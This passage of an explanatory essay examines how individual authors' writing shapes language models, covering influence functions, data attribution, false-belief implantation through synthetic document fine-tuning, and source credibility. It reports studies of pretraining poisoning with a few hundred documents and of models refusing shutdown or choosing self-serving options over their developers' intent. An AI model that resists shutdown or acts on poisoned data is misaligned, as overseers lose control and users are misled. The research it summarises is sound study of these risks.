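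All the models changed some of their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the changes were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys. A researcher who had concluded that a model's values were closer to Nigeria's than to Germany's could have got a different result by reversing the options. Khan and colleagues used a setting that makes the model choose its most probable answer, so random sampling was not the main cause of the changes.

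Khan and colleagues also tested values indirectly, through hiring. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters into pairs with opposite cultural leanings, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which applicant they preferred. Asking a model to explain its reasons before giving a rating strongly changed its preference between long-term and short-term thinking, but hardly affected its preference about hierarchy. Calling the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager also changed some preferences for the same letters.

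Khan and colleagues' most striking example concerns the value of human lives. In an earlier study, Mazeika and others forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they used a scale with no neutral option. When they added one, the model chose it in every comparison.

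The neutral answers show that the ranking alone isn't reliable evidence of GPT-4o's leanings, but they don't prove that it has none. Post-training could have taught it to choose the inoffensive option when there is one. Claude's preference for "heads" when heads meant a nicer task also appeared only because the text had to continue one way or the other. A forced choice can reveal a small preference, but it can also make indifference look like a strong preference. To tell which happened with GPT-4o, one would need to check whether the same ranking appears in other tasks, such as advice about where to send aid.

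The same criticism applies to part of the worldviews study. The Primals Inventory has no neutral option, and the models always saw its six answer options in the same order. Paraphrasing the statements tests whether their wording matters, but not whether the response format does. People answered on the same six-point scale, so the format can't explain the gap unless it affects models differently. The second questionnaire is less open to this objection because Lopez-Sola and colleagues shuffled its options every time.

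Newer models may be more consistent. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models contradicted themselves much less often when the same decision was framed in different ways. This doesn't settle whether models are consistent in their values, because the chance that a patient has kidney disease depends on the evidence in the prompt, and there is often no comparable evidence about whether the world is good.

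### How steady a perspective has to be

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes models' beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. Changes in the surrounding text easily alter these beliefs, and a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

People also give different answers when a survey has more options, and they judge two job applicants differently side by side than one at a time. Khan and colleagues chose several of their variations because such changes were known to affect people. But they compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with how much one person's answers change when the order of the options is reversed. The worldviews study likewise compares a model's variation between runs with differences between people. Neither comparison shows whether models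 are less consistent than an individual person under the same changes.

A perspective can also survive some kinds of variation better than others. If the columnist's trust in the inflation index depended on whether the answer options ran from left to right, it would be hard to say she had a view of it. If she defended the index in a school debate, it would be no surprise, because she was playing a role. If a long talk with a statistician softened her opinion, she would have changed her mind in the normal way, provided she remembered the talk the next day. A chatbot usually starts its next conversation from the same weights, so apparent persuasion in one conversation may have no effect outside it.

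A person with a consistent perspective can still give inconsistent opinions. Someone who judges every figure by its publisher's interests will trust one report and distrust the next, and may answer the question "Do you trust official statistics?" differently depending on which report comes to mind. Holding a perspective depends more on consistent reasons than on consistent answers.

A better test of the fine-tuned model would therefore vary the request about the two towns. The researcher could write 20 versions that differ in the order of the tables, the requested length of the answer and the user's occupation, and give them to both the model and a copy fine-tuned on somebody else's essays. Suppose the first model brings up the publisher's interests in 16 versions and the copy in 3. If the 16 are spread evenly over the formats and occupations, it is reasonable to say that the model holds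 that part of the columnist's outlook. If they include every version in which the user is a journalist and few of the others, the model has more likely learned how to talk to journalists.

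## How much one author's writing changes a model

When a researcher fine-tunes a model on the columnist's essays, the model trains only on them at that stage. Most authors' work reaches a model only in pretraining, as a tiny part of an enormous collection. At 1,500 words each, her 300 essays come to 450,000 words, or roughly 600,000 tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). Her essays would make up about one part in 25 million of a collection that size.

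### Why the share misleads

The fraction can understate her effect because it counts recipes, match reports and computer code, which hardly affect what a model predicts about unemployment. On a subject as popular as inflation, her essays are still outnumbered by the work of thousands of economists and reporters. But she may have written much of what exists on a smaller subject. If she wrote 25 of the 40 articles ever published about a discontinued survey of market-stall prices, a model would learn about that survey mostly from her.

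Repetition also affects how much of a text a model memorizes. Wei and colleagues added book passages, biographies and test questions to pretraining data, some once and others up to 256 times, and then tested the models for memorization. More copies led to stronger memorization, but the same number of copies had a weaker effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. When the added texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model no longer showed memorization of them by the end. Memorization was stronger when the texts appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training.

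After many repetitions, the larger model recalled people's details from their names alone more accurately if it had trained on varied paraphrases of their biographies rather than identical copies. The columnist makes the same few points in 300 different ways, so her work resembles the paraphrases more than the copies.

Sometimes the size of the corpus hardly matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents, with fewer tokens in total than the columnist's essays, could teach a model an artificial response to a rare phrase, whether the corpus held 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. This is probably because no other document used the phrase, so the rest of the training did not counteract the response. Other documents do discuss unemployment, so training on them can counteract the columnist's opinions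 about it.

### Removing a document and training again

The cleanest way to define a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again from the start, and compare the two models:

influence of x = f(θ) − f(θ₋ₓ)

Here θ stands for the weights of the model trained on everything, and θ₋ₓ for those of the model trained without document x. The function f measures some output, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model continues "The fall in unemployment is" with "convenient". Suppose this probability is 0.41% with the columnist's essays in the training data and 0.40% without them. The essays' influence on that word is then ln 0.0041 − ln 0.0040, or about 0.025. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the documents, so a fair comparison would average over several runs.

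Retraining is far too expensive to do for every document. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, needed about 20,000 hours of processor time for each training run of a fairly small model. Researchers therefore use influence functions, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s. Instead of removing a document, they estimate what would happen if training gave it slightly more weight:

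I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Reading the formula from right to left gives the steps of the calculation.

- ∇L(x, θ) lists how fast the model's error on document x would rise if each weight increased a little. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which more training on x would push the weights.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average error over the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the push where the rest of the data holds the weights firmly in place, and enlarges it where the weights can move freely.
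- ∇f(θ)ᵀ lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. Multiplying by it adds up the effects of all the changes on that one output.

With a single weight, the formula is −f′ × L′ ÷ H. Suppose that increasing the weight lowers the error on one of her essays at a rate of 0.2 and raises the log-probability of "convenient" at a rate of 0.5. Then L′ is −0.2 and f′ is 0.5, so if H is 4, the score is 0.025. If the rest of the data constrains the weight ten times as strongly, H is 40 and the score is 0.0025.

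The formula also shows why her share of the corpus is a poor guide to her influence. The estimated effect of removing one of N documents is the score divided by N, so it depends on N × H, which is a total over all the documents because H is their average. For a weight that matters only for unemployment, a million extra recipes would reduce her share but add almost nothing to this total, whereas a million extra articles about unemployment would increase the total and shrink her influence. In a real model, the recipes would also reduce her influence a little, because different subjects share weights.

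A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it exactly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. For example, they looked for the pretraining texts that most influenced an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the top texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the largest model, the top texts included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a departing crew, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

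If larger models generalize by theme in this way, the columnist's essays on burglary could affect what a model writes about unemployment. But Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, and they warn that influence functions describe small changes around the finished weights. The method can therefore miss a document that helped a model form a concept early in training, even if later learning depended on that concept.

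### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to test whether models rely on different documents for facts and for reasoning. The researchers gave two Cohere models 80 questions each. Half asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

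For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the figures were about 7% and zero, although other documents in the sample contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps. Documents showing how to do such a calculation did rank highly, including one with a JavaScript function for the equation of a line. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas each factual question mostly relied on different documents.

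Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. That influence was not necessarily spread more evenly. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, though this may have been noise. The 5 million documents were only a sample, so they may have left out rare but highly influential texts.

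A model might know that a certain survey left out market stalls only because the columnist reported it. Her habit of asking who gains from a figure is more like a procedure, which a model could learn from thousands of writers who apply it to different figures. If so, her facts would be easier to trace to her than her outlook would be. The comparison with calculating a slope is imperfect because every textbook uses the same method, while writers disagree about how to judge an official figure.

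*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't always produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues had some evidence in the method's favour. When they removed the highest-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

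### What newer attribution research has changed

A more specific reason for caution is that attribution methods can miss more of the relevant documents when an author repeats herself. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents each answer came from. When a single document stated each fact, TRAK, a common attribution method, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC, the method Ruis and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%.

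A document usually states a fact in a few tokens, but standard methods average over all the tokens in the document. They also lose the signal from what the model has learned best, because training adjusts the model less for tokens it already predicts confidently. At 99% confidence, only a hundredth of the adjustment remains for the method to detect. Yu and colleagues corrected for this effect and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents they found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

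This makes one of Ruis and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Many documents explain how to calculate a slope, so each one's influence may look weak partly because the method handles repetition poorly. That would not explain why the same documents influenced answers to several slope questions.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that the scores of single documents don't add up to the effect of a group. Suppose a researcher removes one of the columnist's 300 essays, retrains the model and finds no change, because the other 299 make the same complaint. Repeating this for every essay could produce 300 scores of zero, even if removing all 300 together would change the model. Matlin and colleagues also warn that a document's past influence is weak evidence of the value of adding more like it. A model might learn a good deal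 from the columnist's first essays on a subject and almost nothing from the next hundred.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can trace both facts and style to training documents. The method adjusts a model towards a text it has generated, and also away from it, then checks which training documents the model now predicts better or worse. The paper still describes finding the sources of a model's output as an open problem.

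### A hundred and twenty-five edits to Wikipedia

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a small group of volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. They are a better test case than most authors because Wikipedia records every edit and developers commonly give its text extra weight in training. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 of the group's edits to 115 articles and concludes that the edits measurably affect how language models handle animal welfare.

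Brazilek and colleagues first used TrackStar, a method that checks whether training on a passage would push a model's weights in the same direction as training on a given question. They paired 36 passages by the volunteers with 36 other passages from the same articles, on subjects such as company history. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the volunteers' passages made up 68% of the five highest-scoring passages per question. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, the volunteers' share was 52%, about what chance would produce.

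The second method, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of a training run to estimate the effect of removing each document. Brazilek and colleagues used it on a Llama model with 1 billion weights after fine-tuning the model on 118 of the volunteers' passages and 118 random pieces of Wikipedia. They did this five times with the documents in different orders. Each time, the volunteers had written all ten of the most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions and four to six of the top ten for the other questions.

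Finally, they fine-tuned one model on only the volunteers' passages and another on only the random ones. They tested both on animal-welfare text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. Perplexity was 11.9 before fine-tuning, 8.4 after training on the volunteers' passages, and 12.4 after training on the random ones. The paper calls the test text "held-out", but its description of the method suggests that each model was tested on passages it had trained on, which would make the drop to 8.4 unsurprising.

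The three results agree, but they don't fully support the conclusion. None of the comparisons includes animal-welfare text by other writers. A passage about battery cages would probably have more influence on questions about eggs than a passage about store locations, whoever wrote it. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of how the volunteers presented the subject from the effect of the subject. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells its users.

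Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect of the volunteers' edits would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Their calculation compares the sizes of two pretraining collections and allows for the extra weight that Wikipedia receives. But they measured the effect in fine-tuning, where the edits made up half of 236 documents. The edits would be a far smaller share of a full pretraining collection. Brazilek and colleagues add that news articles report the same broken promises about cage-free eggs, which reinforces the association. That is probably true, but a model would then learn much of the association without the edits, so the edits' own influence would be smaller.

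Across the five runs, the passages that most consistently ranked highly gave specific commitments, dates and organizations rather than brief statements of a politician's position. This fits what Ruis and colleagues found about facts, and it suggests that the columnist's reporting may leave a clearer trace than her opinions.

### Writing for AI

Some authors hope to influence models. In a January 2025 newspaper column, *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that persuading the models "even a smidgen" increases a writer's influence, because people increasingly get their information from language models. Cowen also argues that writers can gain a kind of immortality, because a model that has processed most of their work will roughly capture how they think, and their grandchildren can use it to find out.

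A model can tell the columnist's grandchildren what she would have thought just by simulating her when they ask, but to persuade the model, she would have to change its answers to people who have never heard of her.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further than Cowen. In *You Should Write More Online*, he says he thinks people who stop writing online are erasing their values and preferences from future models. He expects early writing to matter most, since later models will learn partly from text that earlier models generate. As evidence of his own influence, he reports that models can identify his anonymous comments. He also mentions a "Gwern" persona that often appears when a conversation turns to the nature of language models. Janus, who wrote "Simulators", traces the persona to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3, when few other people were asking what it might be like to be such a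 system. This is only an anecdote, but it is plausible for the same reason as the market-stall survey: Gwern had very little competition on the subject.

The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* reports that people disagree about whether a writer's influence on models will grow or fade. An argument in today's training data might gain influence with each generation of models, or more capable models might rely less on human opinions as they learn to reason for themselves. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, expects "an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence".

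Scott Alexander is also sceptical. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, he asks whether a good essay in favour of atheism would make future models more likely to be atheists. If a model takes a weighted average of everything people have written about religion, his essay will be "a drop in the ocean". He expects post-training to dominate anyway, because companies won't leave a sensitive subject like religion to the training text. And if a very capable model can reason through the question independently, it will soon get further than his essay. Anyone who writes for AI needs a theory of how an essay can still matter somewhere between averaging and independent reasoning.

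The first objection is convincing for atheism, which people have written about for thousands of years, but much weaker for subjects that few people have written about. It also leaves out the essay's human readers. If the columnist persuades 50 other journalists to ask who publishes a figure, their articles enter the training data too. Retraining the model with only her essays removed would not measure this indirect effect, which could easily be larger than the direct one.

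Some experimental evidence bears on the second objection. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data that included a little text favouring one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.001% of the data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, increased its preference for the favoured side from 52.5% to 63.7% on new comparisons. That was about 520,000 tokens, slightly fewer than the columnist's 600,000, though her share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be 250 times smaller.

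Graf and colleagues then gave the models post-training that included none of this text, and the difference fell from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. The effect on the largest models also mostly disappeared at the higher shares they tested. Alexander expects developers to train models to be neutral on sensitive subjects, but here ordinary post-training removed most of a preference it wasn't designed to address.

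Tice and colleagues found a more lasting effect. They tested models on questions in which an AI must choose between acting as its developers intend and serving its own goals, such as avoiding a shutdown. Their ordinary base model chose the self-serving option 45% of the time on one set of questions. Another model, trained on the same data plus machine-written documents about AI systems behaving well, chose it 9% of the time. The added documents made up about 1% of that model's training data. After both models received the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%.

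Post-training doesn't always erase what a model learned earlier. But the added documents contained about 5.5 billion tokens, as much as 9,000 columnists would write. Documents about AI systems behaving badly slightly increased bad choices in the base model, yet after post-training that model made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. Even an author who could influence pretraining would have trouble predicting the effect on the finished assistant.

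Alexander is probably right that one essay on a popular and sensitive subject will make no noticeable difference. The columnist has the best chance of affecting a model's weights if she supplies facts or explanations that few others offer, on a subject where developers have no particular answer in mind. A chatbot that searches the web could also retrieve her essay while answering a question, however small her share of the training data, but this would affect only that conversation.

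### Whether small influences add up to a viewpoint

A model can learn a viewpoint from its authors even if removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Suppose that each of 10,000 sceptical writers raises the log-odds of the model making a suspicious remark by 0.0003, and that these effects simply add up. One writer would raise a probability of 1% to about 1.0003%, but all of them together would raise it to about 17%. The effects would not add up so neatly in a real model, as Matlin and colleagues' warning implies, but the example shows why negligible effects can have a large total.

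Another of Tice and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this. They used a filter to remove text about AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining data, and trained a model on what was left. The rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 31% on the same questions about AI behaviour, and from 40% to 22% on a second set. A handful of the removed documents is very unlikely to have caused all of this. But the filter also removed neutral discussion, so the filtered model knew less about AI, which may explain part of the change.

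Writers' influences on a model add up only when they point in the same direction. Many other writers share the columnist's suspicion of official figures, so their influence reinforces hers. Few may share her fondness for ending a column on a number, and other writers' habits will largely cancel it out. If a model's outlook is the sum of these influences, it will contain what she has in common with others and almost nothing that is peculiar to her.

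It might then seem that the model's viewpoint is the average of its authors' views. But an average of viewpoints need not be a viewpoint that anyone could hold. Imagine three writers who disagree about the inflation index:

| Writer | Does the index ignore what poor households buy? | Should the government scrap an index that does? | Should it scrap this one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
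| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |

Each writer's views are consistent, but most of the writers think the index has the fault, most think the government should scrap an index with that fault, and most want to keep this index. A model that adopted the majority's answer to each question would contradict itself.

Guessing which sort of author is writing reduces a model's errors, so pretraining doesn't reward this kind of averaging. A model that blended all its authors might use "convenient" as often over the whole corpus as one that could tell them apart, but the blended model wouldn't have learned that authors have different outlooks.

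How well a model distinguishes between authors depends on how much it has seen of each. Gwern's persona suggests that a prolific and much-discussed writer can remain distinct, but Wei and colleagues' results suggest that this is harder for an ordinary person. They added conversations to the training data in which people with assigned personalities spoke under usernames. Given a username, their models did hardly better than chance at choosing the right personality from ten. Given a personality, the best model picked the right username 34% of the time, but only for conversations that had appeared 64 times. The columnist's essays contain far more text than these conversations, but a model might still represent her as a general type, the sceptical commentator, and retain little that distinguishes her from the others.

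When a user asks an assistant whether to trust the inflation index, it has to give a single answer, which may not reflect the balance of opinion in its training text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied this with survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They post-trained base models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's. When the models answered directly, they favored the group with more training examples even more heavily than its share of those examples. When they reasoned first, their answers stayed close to that share.

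The models also leaned towards the larger group on questions that the training had not covered, though less strongly. They had apparently learned something about which opinions go together, since averaging the training answers would not produce an answer to a new question. Liu and colleagues controlled the post-training data, so their results don't show that pretraining also exaggerates majorities. They do show that a model trained on many examples can adopt the largest group's outlook, and hold it more consistently than it appears in the examples, instead of blending them evenly.

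To find out how much the columnist contributes to a model's suspicion of whoever publishes a figure, a researcher with enough money could retrain the model twice, once without her essays and once without any writer who shares that suspicion. If the first version still brought up the publisher's interests when a user compared two towns, but could no longer write a convincing column under her name, her essays would have taught the model to imitate her, while the habit would have come from other people. If the second version lost the habit, the outlook would have come from the whole group of writers, with the columnist contributing only her share.

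## Whether a model believes what it reads or records who said it

A model could learn from the columnist's essays that official statistics are unreliable, or that she thinks they are. It adopts her opinion only if it endorses the claim rather than just attributing it to her. A model that attributed every claim to its author could describe her views perfectly and still tell a user to trust the inflation index.

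Whether a model believes an author's claims or records that she made them depends on the other documents in its training data. Suppose she writes "the index misleads" rather than "I think the index misleads", with her name at the top of the page. Training can lower the error on that sentence by making "misleads" more likely after "the index" everywhere, or only under her name. If hundreds of economists write that the index is accurate, the general change raises the error on their articles, so training favours tying the claim to her. If nobody else discusses the subject, the general change doesn't raise the error on other documents. This suggests that a model will attribute disputed opinions to the people who hold them and endorse claims that nobody contradicts.

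A language model may not favor a claim just because it is true. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models with up to 3 billion weights trained on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed a coherent false rule, models of all sizes generally showed no preference for the correct ones. They did prefer correct solutions to those following one false rule of a different kind, and the paper does not settle why. In real training text, by contrast, a true claim usually appears more often than any particular false one and agrees with more of the other documents.

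### Implanting false claims

Researchers can test for endorsement by training a model on a false claim it is unlikely to have learned elsewhere. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims in *Believe It or Not*, using synthetic document fine-tuning. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text. In most of their experiments, they trained each copy of the model on only one false claim.

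The claims came in four classes, from the most plausible to the least:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
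| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

A model can repeat a sentence it has only memorized, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth. One of their false claims, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, illustrates the three parts of belief depth.

The first part is generality, meaning that the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. The researchers asked the model for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. The second is robustness. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The third is internal representation. They trained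 a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones, and checked whether it classified the implanted claim as true or false.

Most of the claims, apart from the egregious errors, did well on the behavioural tests. The models used them in tasks quite unlike the training documents and often defended them in debate. They also gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the documents were all in English. Longer reasoning made little difference. A smaller reasoning model sometimes cited the usual advice of 350°F but still answered 450°F. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

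Models trained on egregiously false claims did not hold to them consistently. One model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it, so it is hard to say that the model either believed or disbelieved the law.

Standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, again except for the egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on a smaller model, searching for any single direction in its activity that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. This exposed the subtle and egregious errors, but it failed for all the claims about events after the training data ended and for three of the five about earlier events. Even where the test succeeded, it doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claim, since the probe may have picked up on an oddity of the synthetic documents,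 such as their frequent use of words that express surprise.

Someone who thinks that models only simulate could reply that the fine-tuned model was playing a person from a world with hotter ovens. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against this. They told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, and it did so convincingly until they also told it to scrutinize its answers. Then it largely gave up the claim, whereas the fine-tuned models mostly kept theirs under the same instruction. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that role-play and sensitivity to context remain possible explanations, so researchers have to check each implanted belief rather than assume that the method worked.

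The columnist's 600,000 tokens are on the low side for this method, because the implanted beliefs typically appeared after 1 to 5 million tokens, though repeating a smaller set many times also worked for the more plausible claims. Models trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the claim just as well as models trained on varied documents, but they were worse at applying it to related problems. In this respect, 300 essays that apply the same complaint to rents, burglary and unemployment are better material than 300 versions of one essay.

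### Whether it matters who makes the claim

If models weighed their sources during training, a claim attributed to a famous university should be easier to implant than the same claim from an unnamed source. Slocum and colleagues tested this by rewriting their documents in three versions. One attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed names and affiliations. The models believed the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some of the tests, but it also made the documents more generic. In a related experiment, making the documents more consistent with one another and more direct about the claim had a much larger effect than making them realistic.

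Explicit warnings also had limited effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. A longer notice that listed the false parts did no better on the plausible claims. When asked directly, the models could easily identify such documents as untrustworthy, but this ability apparently had little effect on what they absorbed.

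One change that did prevent belief was to train a model on conversations in which an instruction told the assistant that a set of claims was false and that it must pretend they were true. Slocum and colleagues found that when they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a part but not how it ordinarily answers. This is close to attribution, since the model associated the claims with a particular situation rather than treating them as true of the world. The same instruction was less effective at preventing belief when it appeared at the top of a plain document.

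An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding about credibility. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Their fine-tuning data contained questions and answers about the aliases, which might indicate that xyz was a queen, and separate definitions of who each alias was. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source names. Source A's definitions always agreed with the answers, and source B's never did.

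In a second stage, the model trained only on new definitions from both sources, with no questions that could show which were right. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had come from source A. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew with model size. When source A was right 95% of the time and source B 5% of the time, the model relied more on A's false definitions than on B's true ones.

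A model can learn to trust a source without keeping a record of which claims came from it, much as people often remember a claim after forgetting where they heard it. In the standard version of the experiment, the model absorbed more from source A, but a probe couldn't tell from the model's activity which source had defined an alias. When it answered, the model apparently had no record of where the definition came from. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the source's name in the definition, so word order can affect whether such a record survives.

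*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result. Its models were trained on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news outlets, along with examples of how some of the chatbots actually behaved. The examples matched one outlet's descriptions more often than the other's. For chatbots without examples, the models learned to favor the more accurate outlet's descriptions.

Both sets of results could hold because the experiments differed in how useful the source's name was for prediction. In the two earlier experiments, the name predicted which claims would agree with the rest of the training text, so relying on it lowered the model's prediction error. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, every document supported the same claim, so knowing whether a university or an unknown baker wrote a document would not have improved the model's predictions about ovens.

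Using 40,000 documents may also have hidden a preference for credible sources. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on a claim and treats each document as independent evidence. A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9 whenever it makes the claim, and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. After four documents, the odds are about 6.6 to 1 with the better source and 5 to 1,000 with the weaker one. After 40 documents, even the weaker source has raised them to about 11,000 to 1, so the reader would be nearly certain of the claim with either source.

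This can't explain why the models ignored the warnings, since a careful reader would not be persuaded by 40,000 documents that were each labeled false. Training adjusts a model to predict the text, and a warning doesn't make 450°F any less likely to appear in the text below it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' evidence also comes from artificial data and random tags, and they have no conclusive explanation for the effect. On present evidence, the columnist's reputation would do little to make a model endorse her claims. A record of being right might do more if other training documents kept confirming what she reported.

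### Claims in the prompt

Models respond to sources more readily when the source and the claim are both in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models adopted a false claim far more often when the prompt credited it to a seemingly credible outside source than when the user simply stated it. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy increased. The effect varies by model. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model deferred to a misleading source 1.3% of the time when the source's stated reliability was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. A Claude model's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.4's hardly changed.

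Models do worse when they have to judge a source for themselves than when they are given a stated percentage. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models' own ratings of sources correlated moderately, at 0.41, with independent reliability ratings. But how much a source shifted the models' beliefs correlated at only 0.03 with its reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at taking a source's reliability into account.

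When a claim appears in a prompt, a model can usually say that it came from there. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about false claims, each preceded by the claim in that marked part. They then tested it on claims it had not seen in training, and counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, which nearly always cited the prompt when it went along with a claim. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

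The new model came close to models fine-tuned separately on each claim on questions about a claim's consequences and on rough estimates. But ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning produced firmer belief in two tests that challenged the false claims. In one, the questions took the truth for granted. For example, to challenge the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, a question might ask for the best ferry routes for seeing the city's skyline. In the other, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it.

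Claims about events after the training data ended were the easiest to implant with ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, but here they were a weak point. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model knew nothing else about these events, so it attributed the claims to the prompt. With ordinary fine-tuning, the claims are already in the weights and the prompt contains nothing to attribute them to.

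Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on the claims without citing the prompt, which made it cite the prompt less. They caution that this may only have taught it to leave out the source. They found no sign that the model was privately rejecting the claims, since words such as "false" and "wrong" were no more prominent in its internal activity than when it recalled true facts. But this evidence is indirect, and a model that leaves out the source may still treat the claim as somebody else's.

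### Keeping track of who believes what

A model can attribute an opinion to the columnist only if it can distinguish what she believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced questions that test this. In one task, the user writes "I believe that", followed by a claim, and then asks "Do I believe that?" about the same claim. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true.

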